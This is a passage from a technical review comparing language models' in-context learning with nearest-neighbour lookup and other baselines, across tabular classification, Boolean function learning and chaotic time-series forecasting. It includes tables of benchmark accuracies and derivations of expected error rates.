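- tight and tight: 20 × (1 + 1) = 40

A row from the wide class is usually closer to rows from the tight class than to rows from its own. kNN therefore assigns nearly every row to the tight class and is right only slightly more than half the time. A better classifier would learn that rows with extreme values belong to the wide class. The trained model reaches 90% accuracy with 16 demonstrations. It may have learned in training that spread often matters, but it has to infer from the prompt which class is wide.

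On the firewall data, kNN improves steadily while the trained model's curve is almost flat. One possible reason is the integer encoding. The columns include port numbers, which identify types of network traffic and run from 0 to 65,535. If their standard deviation were 18,000, each integer would cover 150 ports, so ports 53 and 80 would usually get the same code even though they serve different purposes. kNN and the forest may have been given the exact port numbers.

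On MAGIC, the trained model is ahead of kNN until its accuracy suddenly falls by 13 points, almost to the level of untrained Qwen. Its accuracy on the shuttle dataset also falls, from 96.3% with 256 demonstrations to 82.2% with 512. With 512 demonstrations, kNN scores 98.2%, the forest 99.5% and untrained Qwen 81.1%. An overlong prompt probably didn't cause the drop on MAGIC. Each value takes about four tokens including the comma, so 512 rows of ten columns need a little over 20,000 tokens, well within the length used in training. The model may have written answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read, but this is a guess.

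Categorical data also seems to be a weakness. On splice, where the columns are letters of a DNA sequence, the trained model scores 53.0% with 512 demonstrations, compared with 48.7% for untrained Qwen, 67.2% for kNN and 90.6% for the forest. The paper attributes such failures to text that consists of abstract symbols. It also notes that the training tables had at most ten classes. On a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, the trained model scores 21.5% and kNN 60.5%. The trained model does better on sylvine, where it scores 84.0%, compared with 70.7% for kNN, 59.9% for untrained Qwen and 90.7% for the forest.

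### How well the kNN baseline was set up

The kNN classifier in *MachineLearningLM* always used k = 8, Euclidean distance and heavier weights for closer rows. With eight demonstrations, every one therefore gets a vote, however dissimilar it is to the query. Other studies also do little to tune kNN. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) sets k to the base-2 logarithm of the number of examples and tunes nothing else.

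Scaling the columns probably matters more than the choice of k. The language model received standardised columns, but the paper doesn't mention standardising them for kNN. Without this step, the column with the largest numbers dominates the distance. In the Dry Bean dataset, for example, a bean's area is tens of thousands of pixels, while several measures of its shape lie between 0 and 1. A difference of 1,000 pixels in area would outweigh any difference in these measures. A random forest doesn't have this problem, because its trees split the data on one column at a time.

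A later experiment in *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough check. It also used k = 8 and gave closer rows more weight, but it standardised the numerical columns. The table compares the two kNN baselines on seven datasets that appear in both papers, each with 512 labelled rows.

| Dataset | kNN, *MachineLearningLM* | kNN, Wang and colleagues | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
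| Dry Bean | 58.5 | 90.1 | 83.3 |
| Phishing Websites | 88.7 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| MAGIC | 75.0 | 79.3 | 66.4 |
| Diabetes | 68.8 | 74.3 | 75.3 |
| German credit | 70.0 | 72.2 | 71.5 |
| KC1, software defects | 82.5 | 83.6 | 83.9 |
| Online Shoppers | 89.2 | 87.3 | 88.4 |

The trained model beats the first baseline on five of the seven datasets but the second on only three. The experiments used different test rows and random draws, and several of the datasets are small, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. The 32-point gap on Dry Bean is too large to be chance and suggests, but doesn't prove, that the first baseline used unscaled columns.

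If so, part of the trained model's lead over kNN reflects how the researchers prepared the data, not how either method learns. On Bluetooth, kNN scores 34% with both 8 and 1,024 demonstrations, while the forest improves from 52% to 70%. A single uninformative column with large numbers could also explain why kNN doesn't improve there. Scaling can't explain the result on ringnorm, though, because all its columns already have similar scales.

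### Irrelevant columns

Standardising the columns doesn't help kNN ignore those unrelated to the label, as two related datasets show. In led7, the task is to identify a digit from seven columns, one for each segment of a digital display. Each segment has a 10% chance of being inverted. Led24 adds 17 columns of random zeros and ones.

Two displays of the same digit differ in 1.3 segments on average, and displays of different digits differ in about 3.1. The 17 random columns add an average of 8.5 differences, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. This random variation is as large as the effect of showing a different digit, so many of a row's nearest neighbours show the wrong digit.

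| Method, 512 demonstrations | led7 | led24 |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 68.8 | 55.8 |
| Random forest | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Trained Qwen | 66.9 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.6 | 9.1 |
| o3-mini | 57.3 | 12.3 |
| Untrained Qwen | 48.4 | 11.7 |

The forest loses no accuracy, because it uses the labels to find the seven useful columns. kNN loses 13 points and the trained model loses more than 18. If training on synthetic tables had taught the model to select columns as a forest does, it should have beaten kNN easily on led24. So the trained model hasn't reliably learned to ignore irrelevant columns. The general-purpose models do even worse, falling to about chance, which is about 10%.

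### General-purpose models and wide tables

GPT-5-mini, o3-mini and untrained Qwen all fall behind kNN as the prompt grows. With 8 demonstrations, the two OpenAI models are slightly ahead of kNN on average, but with 512 they trail it by 9 and 12 points. Accuracy sometimes falls as demonstrations are added. On waveform, a dataset with 21 columns and three classes, GPT-5-mini drops from 44.2% with 32 demonstrations to 32.4% with 512, while kNN improves from 74.1% to 81.6%.

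Maternal health risk, which has six columns, is one exception. GPT-5-mini improves from 41.4% to 73.9% over the same range and nearly matches kNN, which suggests that these models can learn from narrow tables. But on phoneme, which has only five columns, GPT-5-mini falls from 71.5% to 69.6%, while kNN reaches 83.0%.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested the effect of width directly. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 all training and test rows in a single prompt, without tools. To compare datasets, they used the score

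(accuracy − accuracy of always choosing the commonest class) / (accuracy of the best conventional classifier − accuracy of always choosing the commonest class)

On 11 datasets, Claude averaged about 0.42. When the experimenters included the answer as one of up to 60 columns, Claude found and copied it almost perfectly, so the problem wasn't an inability to read a column. Rounding the numbers or asking about fewer test rows at a time made no difference. Moving the classes further apart helped Claude less than it helped the other methods.

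They then varied the number of columns by replacing the original columns with random weighted sums of them, which keeps much of the information. Across 31 datasets, eight conventional classifiers, including three versions of kNN, held steady or improved as the number of columns grew. Claude got worse, and with 16 columns or more it was usually no better than always choosing the most common class.

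A further test used artificial data with only two columns, which the experimenters expanded to as many as 64. The added columns contain no new information, but they aren't noise either, so a row's nearest neighbours stay largely the same. Any method that compares distances accurately should still work well, but Claude's accuracy again fell rapidly. In led24, by contrast, the added columns also mislead kNN.

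With two columns, Claude's answers look much like lookup. Given 60 labelled points and a grid of 400 queries, it agreed on 91% to 92% of them with the closest conventional methods, which included kNN with a small k and Gaussian processes, both of which rely on nearby points. As on the text datasets, part of this agreement arises because accurate methods tend to give the same answers. On wider data, the closest of 252 versions of conventional classifiers agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of queries. kNN did well on wide tables, so Claude's failure there isn't explained simply by it behaving like kNN.

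### Predicting from the same eight rows

Language models have other difficulties with tables besides long prompts. Wang and colleagues gave four open models only the eight rows closest to each query, and compared the models' answers with a weighted vote over the same rows. Unlike the prompts in *MachineLearningLM*, theirs included column names and a task description, so the models could also use prior knowledge. All 19 datasets were public.

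As the pool grew from 16 rows to the full training set, kNN's average accuracy rose from 72.8% to 85.5%. The best language model, Gemma3-27B, rose from 72.7% to 85.3%, a difference from kNN well within the margin of error. The other three models ended two to four points behind kNN.

The measure of similarity affected accuracy far more than the choice between kNN and a language model. Retrieving rows with a text-embedding model instead of comparing the columns directly lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 69.9% for kNN and from 84.2% to 68.5% for Gemma3-12B.

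The models were most useful when the retrieved labels were evenly split. With four of the eight rows in the largest class, Gemma3-27B beat the vote by 3.6 points on average, and two other models also beat it. Evenly split labels give a vote little information, so it is a weak baseline here, but the models that beat it must have used something besides the labels and distances. With five to seven matching labels, all four models did worse than the vote, apparently because they overruled a correct majority more often than they corrected a wrong one. Even with evenly split labels, all four did worse than the vote when the retrieved rows were unusually far from the query.

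Uneven classes explain part of kNN's advantage. In PC3, a dataset of software modules, about nine in ten have no known defects. With a pool of 16 rows, kNN scores 89.9%, about what it would get by always answering "no defect". The language models score between 72% and 80%, so they must be predicting defects too often. kNN's higher accuracy here may not mean it has learned to recognise a defect.

A model built for tables can get more from retrieved rows than a majority vote. *Localized TabICLv2* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model of this kind with an ordinary majority vote among the nearest neighbours, and the model does better on 37 of 38 datasets. The comparison scores predicted probabilities, which puts the vote at a disadvantage because a handful of labels gives only coarse probabilities. Even so, the result suggests that nearby rows contain useful information that a vote does not use,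 and that most of the general-purpose models in Wang and colleagues' experiment failed to use it consistently.

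## Boolean functions, where the true rule is known

A Boolean function turns a string of bits into a single bit. The experimenter chooses the function, so they know the exact rule that connects inputs to labels, and can calculate how accurate lookup should be and how few examples a perfect learner would need. With texts and tables, nobody knows the exact rule, so researchers can only compare one method's learning curve with another's.

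Bhattamishra and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments of this kind in 2023. They used transformers in three settings, which give different results:

- They trained small transformers from scratch on nothing but Boolean prompts.
- They froze GPT-2's pretrained weights and trained only new layers at its input and output.
- They prompted language models with text in the ordinary way, without any further training.

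### Conjunctions, majorities and parities

Each rule depends on some of the bits, and the learner has to find out which. A conjunction gives 1 if every relevant bit has its required value, as in "bit 2 is 1 and bit 5 is 0". A majority gives 1 if more than half of the relevant bits are 1. A parity gives 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1.

If the relevant bits of the string 10110 are bits 1, 3 and 5, the rule depends only on the values 1, 1 and 0. A conjunction that requires all three to be 1 gives 0, the majority gives 1 and the parity gives 0.

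Parity-(10, 2) is the set of parities on ten-bit strings with exactly two relevant bits. In Parity-20, any subset of the 20 bits can be relevant, so ten bits are relevant on average.

### Transformers trained from scratch

Every training prompt had new random strings and a new rule of the same type, so a transformer couldn't succeed by memorising rules. The table shows percentage accuracy on the last string of each prompt. "Averaging" is a simple form of aggregation that weights each bit by how it correlates with the labels across all the demonstrations. The feedforward network is a small neural network trained only on the labelled examples of one rule.

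| Rule | Bits | Strings in total | Always 0 | Nearest neighbour | Averaging | Feedforward network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 28 | 70 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 68.2 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| Majority | 28 | 100 | 55.5 | 67.8 | 80.9 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Parity-(10, 2) | 10 | 140 | 50.6 | 81.7 | 48.5 | 100.0 | 53.7 |
| Parity-(20, 3) | 20 | 140 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 50.7 | 50.2 | 49.1 |
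| Parity-20 | 20 | 140 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

On conjunctions, the transformer makes no errors, while nearest neighbour is only 11 points better than always answering 0. A learner can find a conjunction by elimination. If 1101 and 1000 both have the label 1, bits 2 and 4 can't matter, because each takes both values, so the rule can only require bit 1 to be 1 and bit 3 to be 0. Every demonstration with the label 1 narrows the rule down, however little it resembles the query. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the transformer needed about as many demonstrations as a classical algorithm for learning conjunctions.

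Part of the transformer's lead comes from its training, in which every rule was a conjunction. The feedforward network had no such training. But the transformer still had to infer from the prompt which bits mattered, which requires combining information across examples.

On majority functions, even simple averaging beats nearest neighbour by 13 points. With 28 bits and 100 random strings, the closest string usually differs from the query in seven or eight bits. Two or three of those bits are likely to be relevant, and that many differences often change the majority.

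### Why lookup works on a ten-bit parity

The order reverses on Parity-(10, 2), where nearest neighbour beats the transformer by 28 points. Changing a relevant bit always changes the parity, but only two of the ten bits are relevant, so a string that differs from the query in one bit has the same label 80% of the time.

If two bits differ, the label stays the same when neither bit is relevant, or when both are and the changes cancel out. Of the 45 possible pairs of bits, 28 have no relevant bits and one has two, so the labels match 29/45, or 64%, of the time.

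With more examples, the nearest string is likely to be closer to the query. Of the 1,024 possible strings, 11 are within one bit of the query, counting the query itself. The chance that 140 random strings include none of these is (1 − 11/1024)¹⁴⁰, or about 22%. The same method gives the probabilities for other distances and numbers of examples.

| Bits that differ from the query | Chance that the nearest of 140 strings is at this distance | Chance that it has the right label |
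|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100% |
| 1 | 65% | 80% |
| 2 | 22% | 64% |

The expected accuracy is

0.13 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.64 ≈ 0.79

This is close to the measured 81.7%. Lookup therefore gets about four in five answers right without identifying the two relevant bits.

A learner that identified the correct pair of variables would need far fewer examples. It could test each of the 45 pairs against every demonstration. A wrong pair fits a random demonstration half the time, so the chance that any of the 44 wrong pairs fits all of ten random demonstrations is at most 44/2¹⁰, or about 4%. The calculated learning curves are very different.

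| Random examples in total | Lookup | Testing every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | Over 95% |
| 40 | 69% | 100% |
| 140 | 79% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 100% |

The trained transformer stayed near chance, even though the examples contained enough information for the feedforward network to score perfectly. It also didn't learn to use lookup, which would have given it about 80%, although the same architecture can carry out lookup when trained to imitate it.

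So the failure lies at least partly in the training. The gradients fell almost to zero after a few steps. One plausible reason is that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so a weight change that helps with one rule gives no general advantage on the next. Across the tasks, transformers tended to do better when the rules within a class were similar, but Bhattamishra and colleagues treat the cause of the parity failure as an open question.

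Transformers did learn sparse parities from specially chosen demonstrations, called a teaching sequence. For two relevant bits, the sequence is two strings, each with a 1 in a different relevant position and 0s elsewhere. Both are labelled 1, so a nearest-neighbour vote over them would always predict 1 and be right half the time. Transformers trained on prompts that began with such sequences answered the later queries perfectly. They can therefore combine two demonstrations into a parity rule, at least when the demonstrations directly identify the relevant bits.

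### Why lookup fails with 20 bits

There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so 140 examples cover very little of the space. The nearest example usually differs from the query in four or five bits. On Parity-(20, 3), where three bits are relevant, an example that differs in four bits has the right label 58% of the time, and one that differs in five has it 53% of the time. Averaging over all distances gives an expected accuracy of about 57%, and the measured accuracy was 55.3%.

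On Parity-20, a closer example wouldn't help unless it matched the query exactly, and an exact match is very unlikely among 140 examples. Each bit has an even chance of being relevant, so a neighbour that differs from the query in one or more bits is as likely to have the wrong label as the right one.

Yet the examples together determine the rule. Let wᵢ be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 otherwise. Each demonstration then gives one equation:

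w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ = y, where only whether the sum is odd or even counts

Thirty random demonstrations determine all 20 unknowns more than 99.9% of the time, and a standard method, Gaussian elimination, solves the equations quickly. This makes Parity-20 a clean test of aggregation, and the trained transformers failed it. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that Gaussian elimination may not suit a transformer, because it proceeds step by step while a transformer processes its input in parallel.

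*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) also separates easy rules from hard ones. It proves that a single attention head can represent a conjunction of many bits, and contrasts this with parity, which needs training on intermediate steps to be learned efficiently. However, these results are about one rule stored in the weights, not a new rule in each prompt.

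Lookup needs many examples for most Boolean functions, not only parities. *Counting and Covering in Nearest-Neighbour Representations of Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that an exact nearest-neighbour representation of a random Boolean function typically needs about half of all possible inputs as stored examples, or nearly all of them. Lookup works with few examples only if similar inputs tend to have the same label.

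### Nearest-neighbour heads in GPT-2

Bhattamishra and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to test whether training on text teaches a model anything useful for these tasks. They replaced its input layer with a small network that turned each bit string into a single embedding, and added another small network to produce the label. They trained only these two networks.

On conjunctions, the frozen GPT-2 did somewhat better than nearest neighbour but far worse than the transformers trained from scratch. In another task, lookup was the correct rule. Each prompt had 100 strings. The first 20 had random labels, and each of the other 80 had the label of its nearest predecessor. The frozen GPT-2 became almost perfect at predicting these 80 labels, while a network with the same architecture but random frozen weights did little better than guessing.

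They also looked for attention heads that performed the lookup. For each head, they measured the share of attention that went to the label of the nearest earlier string when the model predicted a new label. They called it a nearest-neighbour head if this share averaged more than half. Repeated runs consistently produced eight to ten such heads of the model's 1,200. Attention can act as a similarity-weighted vote, and these heads put most of the weight on a single neighbour.

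The heads show that GPT-2's pretrained weights contain a mechanism that can support lookup, since those weights were frozen during the experiment and random weights didn't work. But the new input layer was trained on the lookup task, so it could have learned to encode the strings in whatever form suited the existing heads. An ordinary prompt doesn't pass through such a layer, and each bit is a separate token.

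The heads also don't show that GPT-2 uses lookup on other tasks. Bhattamishra and colleagues found the heads while the model was doing a task that required lookup, and they don't report switching them off to see whether accuracy fell. They say they have no evidence that language models learn conjunctions by nearest neighbour, gradient descent or any other specific algorithm.

### Prompting language models directly

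In the setting closest to ordinary use, Bhattamishra and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B on strings of 5, 7 and 15 bits. The prompt contained an instruction to learn a Boolean function from examples, followed by strings and their labels as text. They added examples five at a time, up to 45 for the 5-bit and 7-bit strings and 95 for the 15-bit strings.

On conjunctions and majorities with up to seven bits, all three models matched or beat nearest neighbour. GPT-4 did best, and LLaMA-2-70B performed much like GPT-3.5-Turbo. With 15 bits, GPT-4 still had a slight lead over nearest neighbour, but this is weak evidence that it does better. Each point on its curve came from only 100 rules, which gives a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points.

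Smaller LLaMA-2 models did worse, and GPT-2 failed on both tasks even when inputs had only five bits. The frozen GPT-2 had done much better, but only with an input layer trained for the purpose.

Lookup is a strong baseline on short strings partly because the query is often already in the prompt. With uniformly sampled strings, the query appears among 45 demonstrations about 76% of the time for five-bit strings and 30% for seven-bit strings. For 15-bit strings, it appears among 95 demonstrations about 0.3% of the time. A model that matches the nearest-neighbour baseline on five-bit strings may therefore do little more than find an exact copy.

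On parity, Bhattamishra and colleagues report that the models did better than chance and about as well as nearest neighbour. If the rules were drawn from all parities, as the task's name "Parity-n" suggests, nearest neighbour benefits only when the examples include an exact copy of the query. Copying that example's label when it is present and guessing otherwise would give about 88% accuracy with five bits, 65% with seven and 50% with 15, so a model could score well above chance on short strings without inferring a parity.

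Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that the models must have learned from the prompts, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible Boolean functions of seven bits. The conclusion is reasonable, but this number exaggerates the difficulty, because a model already biased towards simple rules has to distinguish between far fewer functions. There are only 2,187 conjunctions on seven bits and at most 128 majorities.

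### Preferring the simpler rule

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 has such a preference. The inputs were strings of five to seven bits. One possible rule copies the first bit, and the other takes the majority of three randomly chosen bits. Every demonstration fitted both rules, but the rules gave different answers for the query. As in the invented-language test, the model's answer shows which of two strategies it followed.

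GPT-4's answers matched the first-bit rule, which plain lookup wouldn't do consistently. Suppose the three majority bits don't include the first bit, and the prompt contains every string on which the two rules agree. In a quarter of queries, the only neighbour one bit away supports the majority rule. In the rest, there are three such neighbours, and two support the first-bit rule. Copying the label of a randomly chosen nearest string would therefore give the first-bit answer half the time, and a vote among all the nearest strings would give it three quarters of the time.

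A learner can prefer simple rules without any explicit penalty for complexity. Suppose it considers the group of single-bit rules and the group of three-bit majorities equally likely. With seven bits, there are 7 single-bit rules and 35 majorities, so each single-bit rule starts out five times as likely as each majority. If one rule of each type fits the demonstrations, the single-bit rule remains five times as likely. In the six-demonstration example at the start, a learner needed a preference of this kind to select the first-bit rule.

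The learner must already be biased towards simple rules, though. Deora and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences. In simple sequences, each symbol depended on the previous one, and in complex sequences, it depended on the previous three. Transformers trained on both types used only the previous symbol whenever that was sufficient. Those trained only on complex sequences used the previous three symbols even in simple sequences.

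The GPT-4 result may reflect a bias towards the first position rather than towards simple rules in general, because the simple rule always concerned the first bit. Choosing a different bit for each prompt would test this. The experiment also used only 50 prompts per condition.

Deora and colleagues ran a control to check that GPT-4 could also learn the majority rule. They used demonstrations on which the two rules disagreed, labelled them by the majority, and found that GPT-4's answers then agreed more with the majority. But if the rules disagree on every demonstration, every label is the opposite of the first bit. "Invert the first bit" then fits every demonstration and gives the same answer as the majority for the query, so the control doesn't show that GPT-4 can infer a three-bit majority.

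### Longer prompts and newer models

A prompt with at most 95 demonstrations is short by present standards. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used up to 100, but with newer models and several other tasks. In the parity task, the model had to decide whether a binary string contained an even number of zeros. The best scores were 90% for GPT-4o, 83% for Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, and 76% for GPT-4 Turbo. A small neural network scored 95%, which was the highest possible score because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong.

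These scores are not directly comparable with those on Parity-20. The rule was always the same and covered the whole string, so the models had no hidden subset to find. Most prompt types, including the one with the best average score, also described the task in words. A high score could therefore come from following the description, while the small network had to learn the rule from 2,000 examples.

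kNN was the strongest conventional baseline on three of de Wynter's other tasks. It scored 87% at detecting a fixed pattern in a string, where all four language models scored 95% or 96%. It scored 72% at recognising reversed strings, where they scored between 54% and 77%, and 72% at checking a series of operations on a stack, where they scored between 66% and 92%. kNN had 20 times as many examples as the longest prompts, but no description of the task.

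Claude Opus 4.6 also struggles with wide tables when the rule is simple. In Garnelo and Czarnecki's experiments, it failed as columns were added even when the data had no noise and a weighted sum of the columns separated the classes perfectly. A majority rule has the same form, since it compares a sum of bits with a threshold.

A model can know the rule and still give a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tells GPT-5.2 to find the majority in a list of 25 bits, so the model doesn't have to infer the rule. In one published answer, with its separate reasoning mode off, the model counted 13 ones and answered that ones were the majority, which was wrong. Experiments with long strings should also test the model with the rule stated in the prompt, to measure how often it applies a known rule incorrectly.

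Language models can also help find a rule without applying it. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), a language model proposes short programs and a separate procedure checks each one against the labelled examples. The paper reports that this method recovers compact rules from few examples and that the rules also work on longer inputs. Because the evidence from all the examples is combined outside the model, this result doesn't show that the model could combine it within a single prompt.

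The design of *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) would carry over well to Boolean functions. It places the learning curves of Qwen-3 models on numerical functions between the expected error from copying the closest example's answer and the error of a statistical method that assumes the correct kind of function. For Parity-(10, 2) with 40 demonstrations, the corresponding accuracies are 69% and 100%, so even a short prompt could distinguish a model that looks up similar strings from one that finds the relevant bits.

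## Time series: a nearest-neighbour account of the curve's shape

Learning curves on text, images and tables show how much a model gains from more examples, but not how fast it should improve if it only looks up neighbours. Research on forecasting provides a formula for that rate. A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as hourly temperatures, and the task is to continue it. The answers are numbers rather than class labels, but each stretch of the series comes with the values that followed it, so a long series resembles a prompt full of demonstrations. Context length, L, is the number of past values the model receives.

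### Copying an earlier stretch

Time-series foundation models are networks pretrained on large collections of series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. One of them, Chronos, turns each value into a token and predicts the next token as a language model would. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, noticed that Chronos often finds an earlier stretch similar to the latest one and copies what came next. A year later, Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned this strategy into a separate algorithm that needs no training:

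1. Take the last D values of the series.
2. Compute their Euclidean distance to every earlier stretch of D values that doesn't overlap them.
3. Copy the values that followed the closest stretch.
4. If the copy reaches the end of the series, repeat it until the forecast is long enough.

Suppose D is 2 and the series is 1, 4, 9, 6, 2, 7, 8, 3, 1, 5. The last two values are (1, 5), and the closest earlier pair is (1, 4), at a distance of 1. The forecast is therefore 9, 6, 2, 7, 8, 3, 1, 5, then the same eight values again.

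This is kNN with k = 1, except that the neighbour supplies a whole continuation instead of a label. Matching several values helps because one value doesn't show whether the series is rising or falling. Takens's theorem implies that enough consecutive values of one variable usually determine the state of the whole system. Zhang and Gilpin found that the choice of D made little difference to accuracy.

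They also compare parroting to the attention heads that continue repeated text, like those Yang and colleagues disrupted in Pythia 2.8B. If language models learn such heads from text, that could explain why they can forecast numbers at all.

### Parroting and foundation models compared

Zhang and Gilpin tested parroting on 135 simulated chaotic systems with three to six variables each. A chaotic system's equations determine its future exactly, but a small error in the starting point grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 per "Lyapunov time". In the main comparison, they gave each method 512 values of one variable and had it forecast the next 300, which span ten Lyapunov times. They repeated this from 20 random starting points per system.

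Their main error measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

sMAPE = (200/T) Σₜ |xₜ − x̂ₜ| / (|xₜ| + |x̂ₜ|)

Here xₜ is the true value, x̂ₜ is the forecast and T is the number of forecast values. Valid prediction time is how long this error stays below a threshold. Because every forecast of a chaotic system eventually fails, they also used the KL divergence to compare the attractors, the sets of states that the real and forecast systems keep returning to. The table gives average results for series with 30 values per Lyapunov time.

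| Method | Valid prediction time, in Lyapunov times | Mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time | KL divergence between attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parroting | 2.15 | 0.233 | 0.122 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.297 | 0.173 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.440 | 0.345 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.377 | 0.354 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.491 | 0.346 |

Parroting did best on all three measures, using about a millionth as much computation as Chronos. In the main comparison, it also beat Moirai and DynaMix, a model for dynamical systems introduced in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025). It leads partly because forecasts from TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt often drift towards the average of the series and stop oscillating.

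Chronos does better than parroting when the context is short. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it continues the local trend, which works better than copying when there is no close match. Results were also mixed on four other kinds of data, shown in the next table. The turbulence data comes from a simulated fluid flow, and the Kuramoto data from simulated coupled oscillators. The electrocardiogram and circuit data are real recordings.

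| Data | Mean absolute error, parroting | Mean absolute error, best foundation model | KL divergence, parroting | KL divergence, best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulence | 0.403 | 0.382 (Moirai) | 0.028 | 0.005 (DynaMix) |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.624 | 0.684 (Moirai) | 0.065 | 0.099 (DynaMix) |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 (Chronos) | 0.572 | 0.383 (TimesFM) |
| Kuramoto oscillators | 0.004 | 0.004 (Moirai) | 0.001 | 0.010 (Moirai) |

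On electrocardiograms, parroting has the lowest absolute error, but Moirai and Time-MoE have lower squared errors, which give more weight to large misses. Zhang and Gilpin's claim that parroting scores higher than the leading models on turbulence and electrocardiograms is therefore too strong. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between forecasts. On turbulence, for example, parroting's error has a standard deviation of 0.21.

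Copying can also fail badly when a series changes over time. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a test with a wave whose swings first grow and then shrink. The latest small swings match those at the start, so copying leads to a forecast of growing swings. Chronos makes this mistake, while Chronos-Bolt relies on recent values and does much better. The invented-language test also makes copying give a wrong answer.

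### How fast lookup should improve

A longer context helps parroting because it is more likely to contain a close match. How much closer the best match gets depends on the correlation dimension of the data, d. This is the power at which the share of pairs of points within a small distance ε of each other grows with ε:

share of pairs closer than ε ≈ c · ε^d

For points spread along a line, doubling ε doubles the share, so d is 1. For points spread over a surface, doubling ε quadruples it, so d is 2. Chaotic attractors usually have fractional dimensions. The Lorenz system, the best-known example, has three variables, but its attractor has a correlation dimension of about 2.05.

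Now suppose that the L states in the context are like random draws from the attractor. The expected number within ε of the current state is about L · c · ε^d. The nearest one should be at roughly the distance where this number reaches 1:

L · c · ε^d ≈ 1, so ε ≈ (cL)^(−1/d)

The distance to the nearest neighbour therefore falls in proportion to L^(−1/d). Two nearby states move apart by a roughly constant factor on average in one step, so the one-step forecast error falls at the same rate.

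| Correlation dimension d | Reduction in error from a context 100 times longer | Increase in context needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 10-fold | 4-fold |
| 3 | 4.6-fold | 8-fold |
| 5 | 2.5-fold | 32-fold |
| 10 | 1.6-fold | 1,024-fold |

Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, this learning curve is a straight line with a slope of −1/d.

For longer forecasts, the initial error grows exponentially, so valid prediction time should increase by only about ln(L)/d. A context 100 times longer would add 2.3 Lyapunov times for d = 2 and less than 0.5 for d = 10.

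### The fitted exponents

Zhang and Gilpin ran parroting with different context lengths and fitted a power law, L^(−α), to each system's one-step error. The distance to the best match followed a power law with the same exponent. Across systems, α and 1/d had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, so parroting generally improved more slowly on higher-dimensional systems as the context grew.

However, a Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so it would be perfect even if every exponent were twice the predicted value. Because the systems have at most six variables, the result is also weak evidence about high-dimensional data. Most importantly, the exponents come from parroting itself, so they support the derivation of the law for lookup but don't show whether any foundation model follows it.

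In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters series of about a thousand numbers, written as text with no instructions. For most systems, including the Lorenz system, the model's error in predicting the next number fell roughly as a power law in the number of values in its context.

Zhang and Gilpin argue that parroting explains this law, but they compare only its general form, not the exponents. The two sets of exponents aren't directly comparable. For systems without randomness, Liu and colleagues measured squared error, which should fall as L^(−2/d) if the error itself falls as L^(−1/d). They also rounded the numbers to three digits, which limits how close a match can get. A fair comparison would require running parroting on the same rounded series with the same error measure.

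### Other methods with the same exponent

Even an exact match between a model's exponent and 1/d wouldn't prove that the model uses lookup. The next table compares copying with two other ways to learn from a series. The first finds several neighbours and fits a straight-line relationship to them, as the physicists Doyne Farmer and John Sidorowich proposed in 1987. On smooth data without noise, its error is proportional to the square of the distance to the neighbours. The second starts with the known form of the rule and estimates a fixed number of unknown quantities from noisy data, which is aggregation.

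| Method | Error falls as | Exponent for d = 2 | Exponent for d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest neighbour | L^(−1/d) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fitting a line to several neighbours | L^(−2/d) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Estimating a fixed set of unknowns | L^(−1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the Lorenz system, copying has a predicted exponent of 0.49, which would be almost impossible to distinguish from 0.5 in practice. A better test would use many systems of different dimensions d and check whether the model's exponent changes with d.

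The same problem appears in the baselines of Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network from scratch at each context length on a noisy version of the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaos. The network combines all its training examples into one rule, yet its learning curve resembled LLaMA's.

The L^(−1/d) law also doesn't cover strongly random systems, as Zhang and Gilpin acknowledge. Liu and colleagues included series that jump at random between four states with fixed probabilities. A method can learn these probabilities by counting what followed each earlier visit to the current state. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, derive the expected error of such a count:

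expected KL divergence ≈ (M − 1) / 2N

Here M is the number of states that can come next, and N is the number of earlier visits. With four possible next states, the divergence falls from 0.015 after 100 visits to 0.0015 after 1,000. N grows in proportion to the context length L, so the divergence falls as 1/L whatever the dimension. Bao and colleagues trained small transformers on one chaotic system, tested them on another and found approximately this rate.

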